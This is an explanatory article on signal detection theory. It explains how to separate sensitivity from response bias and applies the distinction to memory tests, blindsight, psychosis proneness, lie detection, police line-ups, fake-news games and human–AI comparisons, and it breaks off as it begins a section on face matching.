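Percent correct, H − F and d′ can all rank two people in the wrong order. Brady and colleagues give an invented example in which John and Tim each see 1,000 old objects and 1,000 new ones. John has 800 hits and 150 false alarms, and Tim has 900 and 500, so John scores higher on all three measures. But if Tim were as strict as John, he would have 850 hits and 100 false alarms, which is more hits and fewer false alarms than John. His d′ would rise from 1.28 to 2.32, compared with John's 1.88. In a forced choice between an old object and a new one, Tim would be right 88% of the time and John 79%.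 Brady and colleagues therefore recommend forced choice as the default test of memory, with ratings and a full ROC where that isn't practical.

### Scores that claim to assume nothing

Some researchers use A′ ("A-prime") because it has a reputation for being "nonparametric", or free of assumptions about the shape of the evidence. It estimates the area under the ROC from a single pair of rates, by averaging the largest and smallest areas that a reasonable curve through that point could have. When H is at least as large as F, the formula is

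A′ = ½ + [(H − F) × (1 + H − F)] ÷ [4 × H × (1 − F)]

Averaging the two extremes gives 0.90 for participant A and 0.86 for participant B, but it is itself a guess about the rest of the curve. It implies that B would recognise 72% of the old faces at A's false-alarm rate, compared with 86% under d′. Brady and colleagues say that the assumptions behind A′ are largely untenable once spelled out.

Kornbrot (2005), in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, compared measures using data from four people who judged whether lines were long or short and rated their confidence. Area measures were the most consistent. The area under a full ROC uses every rating, so it needs much less guesswork than A′.

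Kornbrot also compared bell curves with logistic curves, which look similar but have thicker tails, and found that the two fitted about equally well. The choice still matters when a rate is extreme. With A's false-alarm rate, participant B would recognise 90% of the old faces if the curves are logistic, compared with 86% if they are bell curves. B's sensitivity of 98% is far out in the tail, where the two shapes differ most and one or two answers can change the result.

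Perfect rates are even harder to handle, because they make d′ infinite. They are also common. Williams and colleagues found that 20% of the 3,849 people who took a memory test with four colours raised no false alarms. A researcher can either add half a trial to each cell or replace a rate of 0 with 1 ÷ (2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1 ÷ (2N), where N is the number of trials of that kind.

Neither correction can recover the missing information. If the researcher adds half a trial to each cell, a person who makes no mistakes on 20 old and 20 new items gets a d′ of about 4.0. With 200 of each, a person who makes no mistakes gets 5.6, only because the test is longer. The estimate can also be far off when just one cell is zero. If someone recognises 10 of 20 old items and raises no false alarms on 20 new ones, the corrected d′ is 2.0. But a person whose true false-alarm rate was 14% would still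 have about a 5% chance of raising none, and with that rate d′ would be only 1.1.

### Averaging people, and the "average human"

Researchers with few trials per person often avoid infinite values by pooling everyone's answers, but pooling underestimates d′ when people with similar sensitivity use different criteria. If two judges each have a d′ of 2, but one is lenient (c = −1) and the other strict (c = +1), pooling equal numbers of trials from each gives a d′ of only about 1.3.

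| | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 98% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Strict judge | 50% | 2% | 2.00 |
| Both judges' answers pooled | 74% | 26% | 1.28 |

Both judges are on the same ROC curve, but the curve is bowed, so the point halfway between them lies below it. The pooled figures therefore give a much lower d′ than either judge's own. Averaging the two values of d′ would give the right answer here, but each value may be unreliable if it comes from only a few trials. *Calculating Estimates of Sensitivity from Group Data* (Hautus, 1997) therefore investigates when each method is less biased.

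Morey et al. (2008) show that collecting more data doesn't remove the distortion caused by averaging over people or over items. They recommend a hierarchical model, which estimates the differences between people and between items along with the overall result. Averaging over items can also make the evidence look more variable than it is for any one item, as Pratte et al. (2010) illustrate with easy and hard words. If half the old words have a d′ of 3 and half a d′ of 1, the evidence for old words as a group has 1.41 times the spread of that for new words, even though easy old words, hard old words and new words each have the same spread. This may help explain the relatively large differences in spread in two of the data sets that Miyoshi and colleagues used, in which the targets varied in difficulty.

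Pooling also unfairly favours software in comparisons with people. A program with a d′ of 1.5 is worse than both judges in the table. At the lenient judge's false-alarm rate, it would catch 93% of the cases, while the judge catches 98%. At the strict judge's rate, it would catch 31%, while the judge catches 50%. But at the pooled false-alarm rate of 26%, it would catch 81% and appear to beat the "average human", who catches 74%.

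Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, cite a review in which at least 70% of publications comparing people with AI used simple averages of this kind. They reanalysed a 2017 study of a program that classified skin lesions. In that study, the average sensitivity and specificity of 22 dermatologists fell below the program's ROC curve. The area under a curve fitted to all 22 was 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the program. Judging by the shape of the fitted curve, only four of the dermatologists did worse than the average point.

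Oakden-Rayner and Palmer's reanalysis is limited because they read the dermatologists' results off a published graph, and the fitted curve extends to false-alarm rates at which few or none of the dermatologists worked. Their method doesn't always put the doctors ahead. For a program that looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays, they estimated an area under the curve of 0.73 for four radiologists, against 0.77 for the program. But with so few radiologists, the margin of error ran from 0.66 to 0.83, so the data didn't support the original claim that the program was significantly better.

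Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021), in *Human Versus Machine*, are wary of drawing an ROC curve for doctors, because each doctor uses one criterion while a program can use any cutoff. They would plot each doctor as a separate point and work out which doctor or program does best, given the base rate and how much each kind of error matters.

Doctors' criteria can differ widely. In *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, a study of check-ups for couples planning a pregnancy in China, Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024) report that some doctors predicted a bad outcome for almost every patient and others for hardly any. Among doctors with at least 300 diagnoses, the average false-alarm rate was 24%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. They warn that doctors' average performance can fall below a program's ROC curve even when each doctor is as good as the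 program. They compared each doctor with the program separately, allowing for chance, and concluded that the program outperformed 46% of them. When they replaced only those doctors' diagnoses with the program's in a separate part of the data, overall sensitivity rose and the false-alarm rate fell.

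## Whether a measured bias is a decision or part of perception

Some of the doctors in the Chinese pregnancy study predicted a bad outcome for almost every patient. Their c is strongly negative, so they may seem to have chosen a lenient policy. Psychologists often interpret experiments the same way. If a sound or a reward changes people's c but not their d′, many researchers conclude that it changed how people decide but not what they perceive.

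The usual vocabulary encourages people to read a measured bias as a decision. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes response bias as how decisively or cautiously the decision maker sets the criterion, and Abdi wrote in a 2007 tutorial that the sign of c "reveals the participant's strategy". A change of strategy does change c, but some changes in perception have exactly the same effect, so one can't infer the strategy from c.

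The difference matters for the Norwegian radiologists, whose c rose during long batches of mammograms. A reminder to stay alert might help if they had started to demand more evidence, but it wouldn't change what they saw if a long run of healthy breasts had made every image look more normal.

### An illusion that changes only c

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter if they point inwards. Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, simulated ten observers who each judged 1,000 lines as "long" or "short". The lines were 5 cm or 7 cm long. Each simulated observer perceived the length with random error (standard deviation 1.2 cm) and said "long" if the perceived length was more than 6 cm. Outward tails increased the perceived length by 13% and inward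 tails reduced it by 13%.

The researchers programmed the illusion as a purely perceptual effect and kept the criterion fixed at 6 cm. When they analysed the simulated answers in the usual way, the tails affected c but not d′. Anyone who followed the common rule would have concluded that the Müller-Lyer illusion doesn't affect how long lines look.

A 13% change should have affected d′ too, because it changes the 7 cm line more than the 5 cm line. d′ should be about 1.88 with outward tails and 1.45 with inward ones. But Witt and colleagues' diagrams shift both lines by the same 0.8 cm, which leaves d′ exactly the same. The table compares this illusion with an observer who sees the lines correctly but accepts shorter ones as "long".

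| | Average perceived length, short and long lines | Criterion | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No illusion | 5.0 and 7.0 cm | 6.0 cm | 80% | 20% | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Lines look 0.8 cm longer | 5.8 and 7.8 cm | 6.0 cm | 93% | 43% | 1.67 | −0.67 |
| Observer lowers the criterion | 5.0 and 7.0 cm | 5.2 cm | 93% | 43% | 1.67 | −0.67 |

The last two rows give identical answers because each rate depends only on how far the criterion is from the centre of one of the curves. Moving both curves up by 0.8 cm changes those distances just as moving the criterion down by 0.8 cm does. A researcher therefore can't tell from the two rates which one happened, however many answers they collect.

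A c of zero does not guarantee accurate perception either. An observer who knew about the illusion could raise the criterion to 6.8 cm, which would return the rates to 80% and 20% even though the lines still looked too long.

A change in d′ isn't necessarily perceptual either. Suppose an experimenter puts outward tails on all the long lines and inward tails on all the short ones. Sensitivity would be 93% and the false-alarm rate 7%, so d′ would rise to 3.0. But the experimenter could produce the same increase without any illusion by giving a bonus for saying "long" on the long trials and "short" on the short ones.

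Witt and colleagues make an exception for tasks in which there is sometimes nothing to perceive. The illusion can't lengthen a line that isn't there, so only the signal curve moves, and a perceptual effect changes d′. They say that c then reflects only decisions. That is true of the criterion's distance from the no-signal curve, but not quite true of c as defined here, which is measured from the midpoint between the curves. If the signal curve moves up by 0.8 cm and the criterion stays where it is, d′ rises from 1.67 to 2.33 and c falls from 0 to −0.33. The false-alarm rate is a better guide to decisions because it changes only if the criterion moves.

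Few of the judges described so far have a task of this kind. Even a healthy mammogram shows tissue that can look suspicious, and even a new face can look familiar, so anything that strengthens either impression can move both curves.

### Bounces and flashes

Some published conclusions depend on this mistake. When two identical discs move towards each other and cross, people can see them either pass through each other or bounce. A sound at the moment they meet makes people report more bounces. In 2012, Grove and colleagues counted a correct report of a bounce as a hit and found that the sound changed c but not d′. They concluded that the sound strongly affected decisions, and reported no evidence that it affected perception.

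Witt and colleagues reply that the result would have been the same if the sound had made both kinds of display look more like a bounce. Later evidence suggests that the effect is at least partly perceptual. According to Michel and Lau's *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Rolfs and colleagues found in 2013 that the effect can cause adaptation at a specific place on the retina. Vision scientists often take such adaptation as a sign of perception, because a general willingness to say "bounce" shouldn't depend on where the discs appear.

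In another illusion, a single flash accompanied by two beeps often looks like two flashes. Researchers found a lower d′ with two beeps than with none, and took this as evidence that the illusion is perceptual. Witt and colleagues instead compared two beeps with one, and found similar values of d′ (about 0.73 and 0.83) but very different values of c. By the common rule, the illusion would be perceptual in the first comparison and a matter of decision in the second. Witt and colleagues think it is perceptual, because of other experiments that don't rely on this rule.

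### Biases that come from noise

A bias can also be a decision that someone makes because of how their senses work. Suppose a person judges whether dots are drifting left or right, and the standard deviation of the evidence is 1.5 times as large for rightward motion as for leftward motion. If the means are two of the smaller standard deviations apart, a person who uses the criterion that gives the fewest errors answers "right" on only 43% of trials, even though the dots drift right on half of them. The value of c is 0.24, which looks like a preference for "left".

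Rahnev (2021) found that people's biases differed in the direction of the criterion that suited each person's own sensory noise. Someone with such a bias might not change if told to stop favouring "left", and would make more mistakes if they did.

Balakrishnan argued in 1999 that changing base rates or payoffs, the standard way to move a criterion, alters how people encode the evidence but not their decision rule.

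Balakrishnan's argument used confidence ratings. If targets are rare, signal detection theory predicts that people will say no even when the evidence slightly favours a target. Their least confident noes should then include a larger share of the targets than of the other cases, so counting those answers as yeses should increase H − F. For someone with a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 0.5, it should rise from 0.49 to as much as 0.55. But in his data, H − F was highest at the boundary people actually used between yes and no, whether targets were common or rare. He took this to mean that the boundary had stayed where the evidence favours neither answer.

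The usual reply is that confidence ratings are noisy. In the extreme case, a person decides between yes and no properly but then picks a confidence rating at random. If a quarter of that person's noes get the lowest rating, they are a random sample of all the noes, and counting them as yeses lowers H − F from 0.49 to 0.37. H − F therefore still peaks at the boundary between yes and no, even though the criterion has moved. A model with this kind of noise fits Balakrishnan's data well if the boundaries between confidence ratings vary about six times as much as the boundary between yes and no.

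The fit shows that Balakrishnan's results don't rule out a movable criterion, but it doesn't prove that the criterion moved. The model can trade noise in perception against noise in decisions, and the best fits put no noise in perception at all, which is hard to believe. Kornbrot reanalysed line judgements from Balakrishnan's 1999 work and found that people could control their bias voluntarily on every measure except Ω. Balakrishnan had devised Ω, so the dispute is partly about which measure to trust.

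### Other ways to separate perception from decision

Hit and false-alarm rates alone can't show whether a bias is a decision or part of perception, so researchers have looked for other evidence. In a matching task, people adjust a plain line until it looks as long as a line with tails, so they don't need a private standard for what counts as "long". But Morgan and colleagues reported in 2012 that observers can shift their pattern of answers at will without becoming less accurate at telling stimuli apart, so a shifted match could be deliberate.

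Forced choice has similar strengths and limits. If both lines have the same tails, the illusion cancels out, so the task can measure discriminability but not the bias. If only one line has tails, a consistent error suggests that the tails change how long that line looks, though someone who is unsure might favour the line with tails.

Another method is to change which answer goes with which percept. A bias in what people see should follow the percept, while a preference for one answer should stay with the answer. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* (Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner, 2019) used this method and found a sensory bias in 30 of 32 participants. Reviewers who had seen results from six people objected that, with so few trials per condition, finding no response biases was weak evidence that none existed. They also asked why the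 researchers hadn't used forced choice. A decision can also look like a sensory bias under this method, for example when someone thinks "if in doubt, call it clockwise" before choosing an answer.

Confidence can help distinguish the two explanations because each predicts that people will be least sure about different stimuli. If people are judging whether lines are longer than 6 cm and the lines look 0.8 cm too long, they should be least sure about lines that are really 5.2 cm, because those look like 6 cm. If they see the lines correctly but earn more for saying "long", they may switch answers at 5.2 cm and still be least sure at 6 cm. Michel and Lau cite experiments by Gallagher and colleagues in which perceptual biases typically shifted confidence, while biases caused by payoffs didn't necessarily do so. This is probably the most practical test, but it relies on confidence ratings, which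 Balakrishnan's critics consider very noisy. Response times can be used instead, but they can be just as noisy.

Perceptual and decision biases can even act in opposite directions. Michel and Lau describe a 2017 study by Fritsche and colleagues in which a stimulus looked more different from the previous one than it was, while people's decisions were biased towards their previous decision. Only the perceptual bias depended on where the stimuli appeared, and the decision bias grew while people waited to answer. A single value of c would combine the two biases and might be near zero.

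Experiments on animals provide more direct evidence. In 2019, Jin and Glickfeld used light to alter the activity of neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice. This could make the mice either more or less willing to respond, with little effect on discriminability. They varied the light unpredictably from one presentation to the next, probably too fast for the mice to adjust a decision rule.

A bias found in a sensory area of the brain may still be chosen. Kloosterman and colleagues found that people who adopt a lenient or strict strategy adjust how evidence accumulates in sensory brain regions, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Moment-to-moment neural variability uniquely tracks decision bias shifts* (2020). If a strategy can work by changing how evidence accumulates, some biases belong to both perception and decision.

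### Blindsight and the strict criterion

People with damage to the primary visual cortex often say they see nothing in part of their visual field. Some of them can still tell which way a line is tilted or a spot is moving there if an experimenter makes them choose. This is called blindsight, and most researchers regard it as perception without awareness. The most studied patient, GY, lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex after a traffic accident at age eight. He says he has lost all vision to his right, but in some tests he can report the direction of movement there almost perfectly.

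Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that blindsight patients such as GY see consciously, but so faintly and strangely that they don't call it seeing. GY's c was about 2 when he had to say yes or no, and about 0 when he had to say which of two intervals contained the target. Someone with a d′ of 2 and a c of 2 would report only 16% of the targets, with almost no false alarms, but would pick the right interval 92% of the time. That person would seem to have blindsight, although a single weak signal and a strict criterion explain both results.

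How experimenters ask the question also affects the results. *The nature of blindsight*, a 2022 review, notes that some patients do better when asked to report being "aware" of a signal than when asked to report "seeing" it. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) found the usual signs of blindsight in a patient, GR, but a third experiment with more finely graded reports of awareness suggested that GR had degraded conscious vision.

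Michel and Lau accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli. Their best counterexample is an experiment by Persaud and colleagues, who showed the patient GY weaker stimuli on his good side so that he was equally accurate on both sides. GY reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. If the evidence on the two sides were the same, his criterion for reporting awareness would have had to be about 1.7 standard deviations stricter on the blind side. General caution can't explain such a difference in the same person and experiment, and he was just as willing to bet on his answers on the blind side. But his bets tracked his accuracy less well there, as if he knew that he was usually right but not on which trials.

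Phillips replies that equal performance doesn't mean equal experience. A colour-blind driver can tell from the lamp's position that a traffic light means stop, and will be right as often as anyone else. If vision on GY's blind side differs as much from his normal vision, he might naturally use a stricter criterion for calling it "seeing". Michel and Lau think this explanation is too convenient. They cite evidence that people with normal sight find it hard to use different criteria for different places, and point out that GY's reports also change within the blind field, for example with the target's speed or contrast.

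Another puzzle is that GY did better in forced choice with stationary targets than the simple theory predicts. In that theory, forced-choice d′ is √2 times yes-or-no d′ because the observer compares two equally noisy pieces of evidence. GY's results with moving targets fit this rule. *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (Yoshida and Isa, 2015) reports higher discriminability in forced choice than in a yes-or-no task for two monkeys with similar brain damage, but not on their unaffected side.

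Both sides agree that an unstable criterion could cause this. If GY's criterion varied as much from trial to trial as the evidence itself, a true d′ of 2 would be measured as only 1.4 in a yes-or-no task, because the extra variation widens both curves. Forced-choice performance would hardly change. Phillips concludes that one conscious signal could still explain all the results. Michel and Lau ask why the criterion should be unstable only for stationary targets, and suggest that GY has no experience of these targets on which to base a criterion.

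They also question whether a strict criterion would support Phillips. Following Witt and colleagues, they distinguish the criterion for answering from a possible perceptual criterion, the amount of sensory activity needed before a person experiences anything. GY could have a c of 2 because he sees something and doesn't report it, as Phillips argues, or because brain damage has made his perceptual criterion so strict that he sees nothing on most trials.

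An experiment that once seemed decisive has the same problem. Persaud and Cowey asked GY to name the place where a pattern had *not* appeared. When a high-contrast pattern appeared on his blind side, he wrongly chose its actual location 62% of the time, almost as often as he chose it when asked where the pattern was (64%). They concluded that he was using unconscious information he couldn't control. But Phillips shows that GY would make the same errors if he gave his usual answer unless he was sure he had seen the pattern, and he was rarely sure.

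Better evidence would come from confidence ratings for detection and discrimination of the same stimuli, with performance matched on the two sides and enough ratings to draw full ROC curves. Phillips's explanation would look stronger if patients' reports of awareness rose and fell with accuracy once they had a suitable scale. In *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) tried different ways of reporting awareness with a patient called SL and got different results. Phillips cites the study in his favour, but Michel and Lau note that SL reported awareness on more than half the trials while performing at chance in four of the five tasks.

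The disagreement is partly about what could count as evidence. As Michel and Lau say, if every difference in criterion is non-perceptual by definition, then awareness can never differ between two conditions with the same discriminability. Michel argues in *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* that many tests already set the standard for attributing unconscious perception too high. Phillips has shown that good guesses and denials of seeing aren't enough to prove unconscious perception. GY's poorly targeted bets are harder for Phillips to explain, but they come from one patient.

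### Expectations in people prone to psychosis

Some theories attribute hallucinations to expectations that outweigh sensory evidence. Tarasi and Romei (2026), in *Predictive Inference Alterations in Psychosis Proneness Show Task‐Dependent Signatures*, looked for a mild form of this in healthy young adults. Participants answered a questionnaire about magical thinking, unusual perceptions and the feeling that ordinary events refer to oneself. Eighty of them looked for faint grey circles in a checkerboard, and the other 62 judged whether dots were moving left or right. Before each trial, a cue gave the true probability (30%, 50% or 70%) that a target would appear or that the dots would move in a particular direction.

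In both tasks, people with higher scores had a lower d′. Their overall c did not differ, but the cues shifted it more. Without separate measures, the researchers could have mistaken poorer discrimination for a stronger reliance on expectations, or missed one of the two.

The two findings may be connected because, as Tarasi and Romei acknowledge, it makes sense to rely more on the cue when evidence is poor. Average accuracy in the circle task was 73.8%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.27 if responses are unbiased. At that d′, the best c after a 70% cue is −0.67. A questionnaire score one standard deviation higher goes with a d′ about 0.135 lower, which moves the best c to −0.74. So at least some of the extra reliance on cues could be a sensible response to weaker evidence.

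The larger shifts in c also can't show whether people saw what they expected, as a theory of hallucinations requires, or just said it when they were unsure. A cue that made every checkerboard look more like it contained circles would change c in the same way as a cue that made people more willing to answer "present".

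## What separating the two has shown about lies, suspects, news, faces and AI-made content

The psychosis study couldn't establish whether the cues changed what people saw or only what they said. For many practical purposes, that doesn't matter. A police force with a new interview method wants to know whether its officers got better at telling lies from truths or just started doubting everyone, and researchers can use d′ and c to tell these apart wherever the bias comes from. Researchers have separated sensitivity from bias in several fields outside the clinic. This has overturned some conclusions and left others unchanged, and in a couple of cases the researchers seem to have misread the numbers.

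### Lies

Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined results from 206 documents on how well people tell strangers' lies from truths in real time, without a polygraph or special training. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 short messages, half of them lies. Across all 24,483 judges, about 54% of the answers were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

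The documents gave both rates for 207 groups of judges. People recognised 47.55% of the lies and 61.34% of the truths. If a lie is the condition being detected, sensitivity is 48% and the false-alarm rate is 39%, which gives a d′ of 0.23 and a c of 0.17. The average of the groups' own d′ values was slightly higher, at 0.24, because averaging the rates first tends to underestimate d′.

A d′ of 0.24 is tiny. Someone with that ability who heard one lie and one truth would pick out the lie about 57% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a "lie" verdict is only 1.23, so if one statement in ten is a lie, that verdict raises the chance that a statement is a lie from 10% to 12%.

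Bond and DePaulo found that d′ did not reveal differences between studies that percent correct had missed, although they had thought it might. The two measures correlated at 0.988 across the 207 groups. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* also reports a nearly perfect correlation, from 14 experiments with 2,349 people and 32,776 judgements, but raw and signal detection measures of bias gave different results.

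The agreement about accuracy is not very surprising, because when d′ is close to zero, the ROC curve is almost a straight line. Percent correct assumes a straight line, so using it distorts the result little. The table shows percent correct for two judges as they become increasingly reluctant to say yes, when each faces equal numbers of the two kinds of case.

| | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
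| Typical judge of lies (d′ = 0.24) | 54.8% | 54.2% | 52.9% |
| Much better judge (d′ = 2) | 84.1% | 81.2% | 73.9% |

Separating the two matters far more when someone asks who is good at spotting lies, or what would help. Bond and DePaulo concluded that the groups in their data differed mainly in how suspicious they were, because groups that caught more of the lies also believed fewer of the truths (a correlation of −0.53). In a second meta-analysis in 2008, they found that people hardly differed in their ability to detect lies and differed more in how readily they believed others.

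*The Dark Triad and the PID-5 Maladaptive Personality Traits* shows how looking only at sensitivity can mislead. Its 207 participants judged 65% of truths and 36% of lies correctly, which is a d′ of about 0.02. Those who scored high on detachment, a tendency to withdraw from other people, caught more of the lies (a correlation of 0.19) but also believed fewer of the truths (−0.21). Both correlations shrank to −0.01 once the researchers controlled for bias, so the detached participants were more suspicious rather than better at telling lies from truths.

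Interview methods can produce the same effect. Some interviewers ask people to tell their story backwards, hoping that liars will find this harder. In *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions*, observers leaned towards "lie" after reverse order interviews and towards "truth" after normal ones. They were no better at telling liars from truth-tellers with the reverse order. A′ was 0.35 for reverse order and 0.38 for normal order, both below the chance level of 0.5. If the researchers had counted only the lies that observers caught, the method might have looked promising.

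Some changes affect both measures, such as adding sound to silent video, which makes people a little more accurate and a little more trusting. Bond and DePaulo found that people who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time and said "truth" 52% of the time, compared with 54.0% and 56% for people who had both sound and picture. Those figures imply a d′ of roughly 0.03 without sound and 0.21 with it.

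The effect of motivation is less clear. In a comparison between different studies, judges accepted 53% of statements from speakers who had a special reason to want to be believed and 57% from other speakers, while percent correct hardly differed. In experiments that varied the speaker's motivation, motivated liars were slightly easier to catch.

The usual experiments also contain far more lies than most conversations. Of the 384 groups in the 2006 review, 343 judged equal numbers of lies and truths. At the average rates, judges would be right 60% of the time if nine statements in ten were true, and 49% of the time if nine in ten were lies. Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, varied the share of truths in three experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 people, and accuracy changed roughly linearly with that share.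 *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data to assess how the usual even split of lies and truths has affected the field's conclusions.

In two of the three experiments in *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, only about a quarter of the trials contained lies, so the researchers measured accuracy with d′ instead of percent correct. In *A tutorial for deception detection analysis*, Zloteanu and Vuorre recommend that the whole field do the same, using models that also account for differences between judges and between messages.

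Comparing people with machines also requires both rates. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*, AI judges in a study led by Michigan State University caught 85.8% of lies but recognised only 19.5% of truths.

| | Lies called lies | Truths called lies | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Bond and DePaulo's review | 48% | 39% | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| AI judges | 86% | 81% | 0.21 | −0.97 |

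In interrogations, the AI caught nearly twice as many lies with about the same d′ because it had an extreme bias towards answering "lie". In other settings it leaned towards "truth", as people do.

### Suspects in police line-ups

In a police line-up, a witness looks for the culprit among a suspect and several fillers, whom the police know to be innocent. A simultaneous line-up shows everyone at once. A sequential line-up shows one person at a time, and the witness says yes or no to each. To compare the two formats, researchers stage a crime and show some witnesses a line-up containing the culprit and others one with an innocent suspect in the culprit's place. H is the share of culprits whom witnesses identify, and F is the share of innocent suspects they identify.

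Many researchers used to compare the two procedures by their diagnosticity ratio, which is H divided by F. Sequential line-ups tended to score higher, and some police departments in the United States switched to them. But the ratio also rises when witnesses simply become more cautious. The invented figures below leave out the fillers for simplicity.

| | Culprits identified | Innocent suspects identified | H ÷ F | d′ |
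|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 60% | 10.6% | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| Sequential | 29% | 4.0% | 7.3 | 1.2 |
| Simultaneous, counting only confident identifications | 40% | 4.0% | 10.0 | 1.5 |

Sequential line-ups have a higher ratio of correct to false identifications than ordinary simultaneous ones only because their witnesses are more cautious. If the police ignore hesitant identifications from the simultaneous line-up, they get the same low rate of false identifications as with the sequential one and catch 40% of the culprits, compared with 29% for the sequential line-up.

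In 2012 Laura Mickes, Heather Flowe and John Wixted supported this argument with laboratory experiments in which people watched a simulated crime and then viewed a line-up. The researchers used participants' confidence ratings to draw an ROC curve for each procedure, then compared the areas under the curves. By this measure, sequential line-ups no longer had an advantage, and simultaneous ones were, if anything, better.

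The diagnosticity ratio is still useful because it is the likelihood ratio of an identification, which a juror can use to decide how much weight to give one. But it can't show which procedure is better, because the police can raise it under either procedure by demanding more confidence from witnesses.

Critics of the ROC method, notably the psychologist Gary Wells, object that a line-up isn't a yes-or-no task, because the witness can pick the suspect, a filler or nobody. If the culprit is absent and a witness guesses in a fair line-up of six people, the guess lands on the innocent suspect one time in six. The other five times it lands on a filler, and the ROC curve doesn't count that as a false alarm. A procedure could therefore get a better curve by drawing wrong guesses towards the fillers, even if no witness remembers the culprit any better.

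Defenders reply that the police don't charge fillers, so a procedure should be judged by how well it separates guilty suspects from innocent ones. This is a good answer for a police force choosing a procedure, but a weaker one for a psychologist studying memory, because the area under the curve mixes the witnesses' memory with the protection that fillers give an innocent suspect.

There are also practical objections to comparing ROC curves. In that fair line-up, even a witness with no memory who always picked someone would choose the innocent suspect only 17% of the time, so the curve stops early. Researchers therefore compare the areas under the curves up to a chosen false-alarm rate, and the choice can affect the result. The comparison also assumes that the police could adopt a stricter standard. If they will act on any identification, however hesitant, a procedure that makes witnesses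 cautious may protect more innocent people.

A real witness usually makes only one such decision, so the curve describes a procedure used on many people. It gives very little information about whether the witness in a particular trial has a good memory for faces.

### True and false news

People seem to be much better at telling true headlines from false ones than at telling truths from lies. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 people in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of the 303 results, and the average difference was 1.12 standard deviations. The comparable difference between truths and lies in Bond and DePaulo's review is about 0.4.

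These figures are Cohen's d, not d′. Cohen's d divides a difference in average ratings by a standard deviation, often the spread among the judges. In the lie studies, both measures describe the same ability, but Cohen's d is about 0.4 and d′ is 0.24. So the 1.12 shouldn't go into the formulas for d′.

People were also better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. News readers in these experiments therefore lean towards disbelief, unlike people judging lies, who lean towards belief. This may be partly because the experiments ask readers to look for falsehoods. Fact-checkers had already debunked the false items, which may be easier to recognise than most misleading stories people come across.

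Pfänder and Altay found that people were much more sceptical of news that went against their politics (a bias of 0.78 standard deviations), but found no evidence that they were worse at telling true from false (discrimination). Researchers who tested only false headlines might mistake this scepticism for sharp judgement, because they wouldn't see the same people rejecting true headlines that went against their politics.

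Mubashir Sultan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development led a meta-analysis of 31 American experiments, covering 256,337 decisions by 11,561 people aged 18 to 88 (*Who falls for fake news*). From the start, it used a signal detection model that estimated d′ and the tendency to call news true separately, using every individual choice (Sultan, 2023). Older adults, Democrats and people who did well on tests of analytical thinking were better at telling true headlines from false ones, according to the Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled*. Because the model separates the two measures, this can't simply mean that those groups doubted more headlines.

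Separating the two has raised the most doubt about a game called *Bad News*. Players learn the tricks that people use to spread misinformation, on the theory that mild exposure protects them later, like a vaccine. *Good News about Bad News* reports a randomised trial with an effect of 0.60 standard deviations on how reliable people thought misleading posts were, close to the 0.52 in an earlier study without random assignment. The researchers called this clear evidence that the game works.

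Readers could rate misleading posts lower because they are better at telling fake from real, or because they are more suspicious of all posts. Suppose a reader calls 70% of fake posts and 30% of real ones fake, giving a d′ of 1.05. If the reader becomes more suspicious but no more discerning, those rates might rise to 82% and 45%. Out of 1,000 posts of which 50 are fake, the reader now catches 41 fakes instead of 35, and disbelieves 428 real posts instead of 285.

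In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham used ROC curves to reanalyse five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game. When the true and fake items were comparable, players had become more likely to call all news false but no better at telling true from fake. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) report a later test with Indian headlines, which also found no evidence of better discrimination.

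Researchers who favour the games can answer that these analyses score players on something the games don't teach. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* explains that the test posts were mostly fictitious, and that researchers chose the misleading ones because they used a particular manipulation technique, whether or not they were false. A player who gives a low rating to a true headline that uses fear to get clicks has learned the lesson, but an analysis of true and false news counts that rating as a false alarm.

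That is a fair point about what the game trains, but it weakens the claim that the game helps people with fake news. Defenders would need to show that players get better at telling manipulative posts from honest ones, using a test that includes honest posts and an analysis that allows for bias. Pfänder and Altay also suggest that getting people to accept more true news would help more than getting them to reject more false news, because people already err on the side of doubt. A game that only adds suspicion would make that bias worse.

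### Faces

Border guards and police officers often have to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Increasingly, software makes the first decision and a person checks it. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, tested how well people catch the software's mistakes. They recruited 814 volunteers and analysed the answers of 801, none of whom had training for the task.

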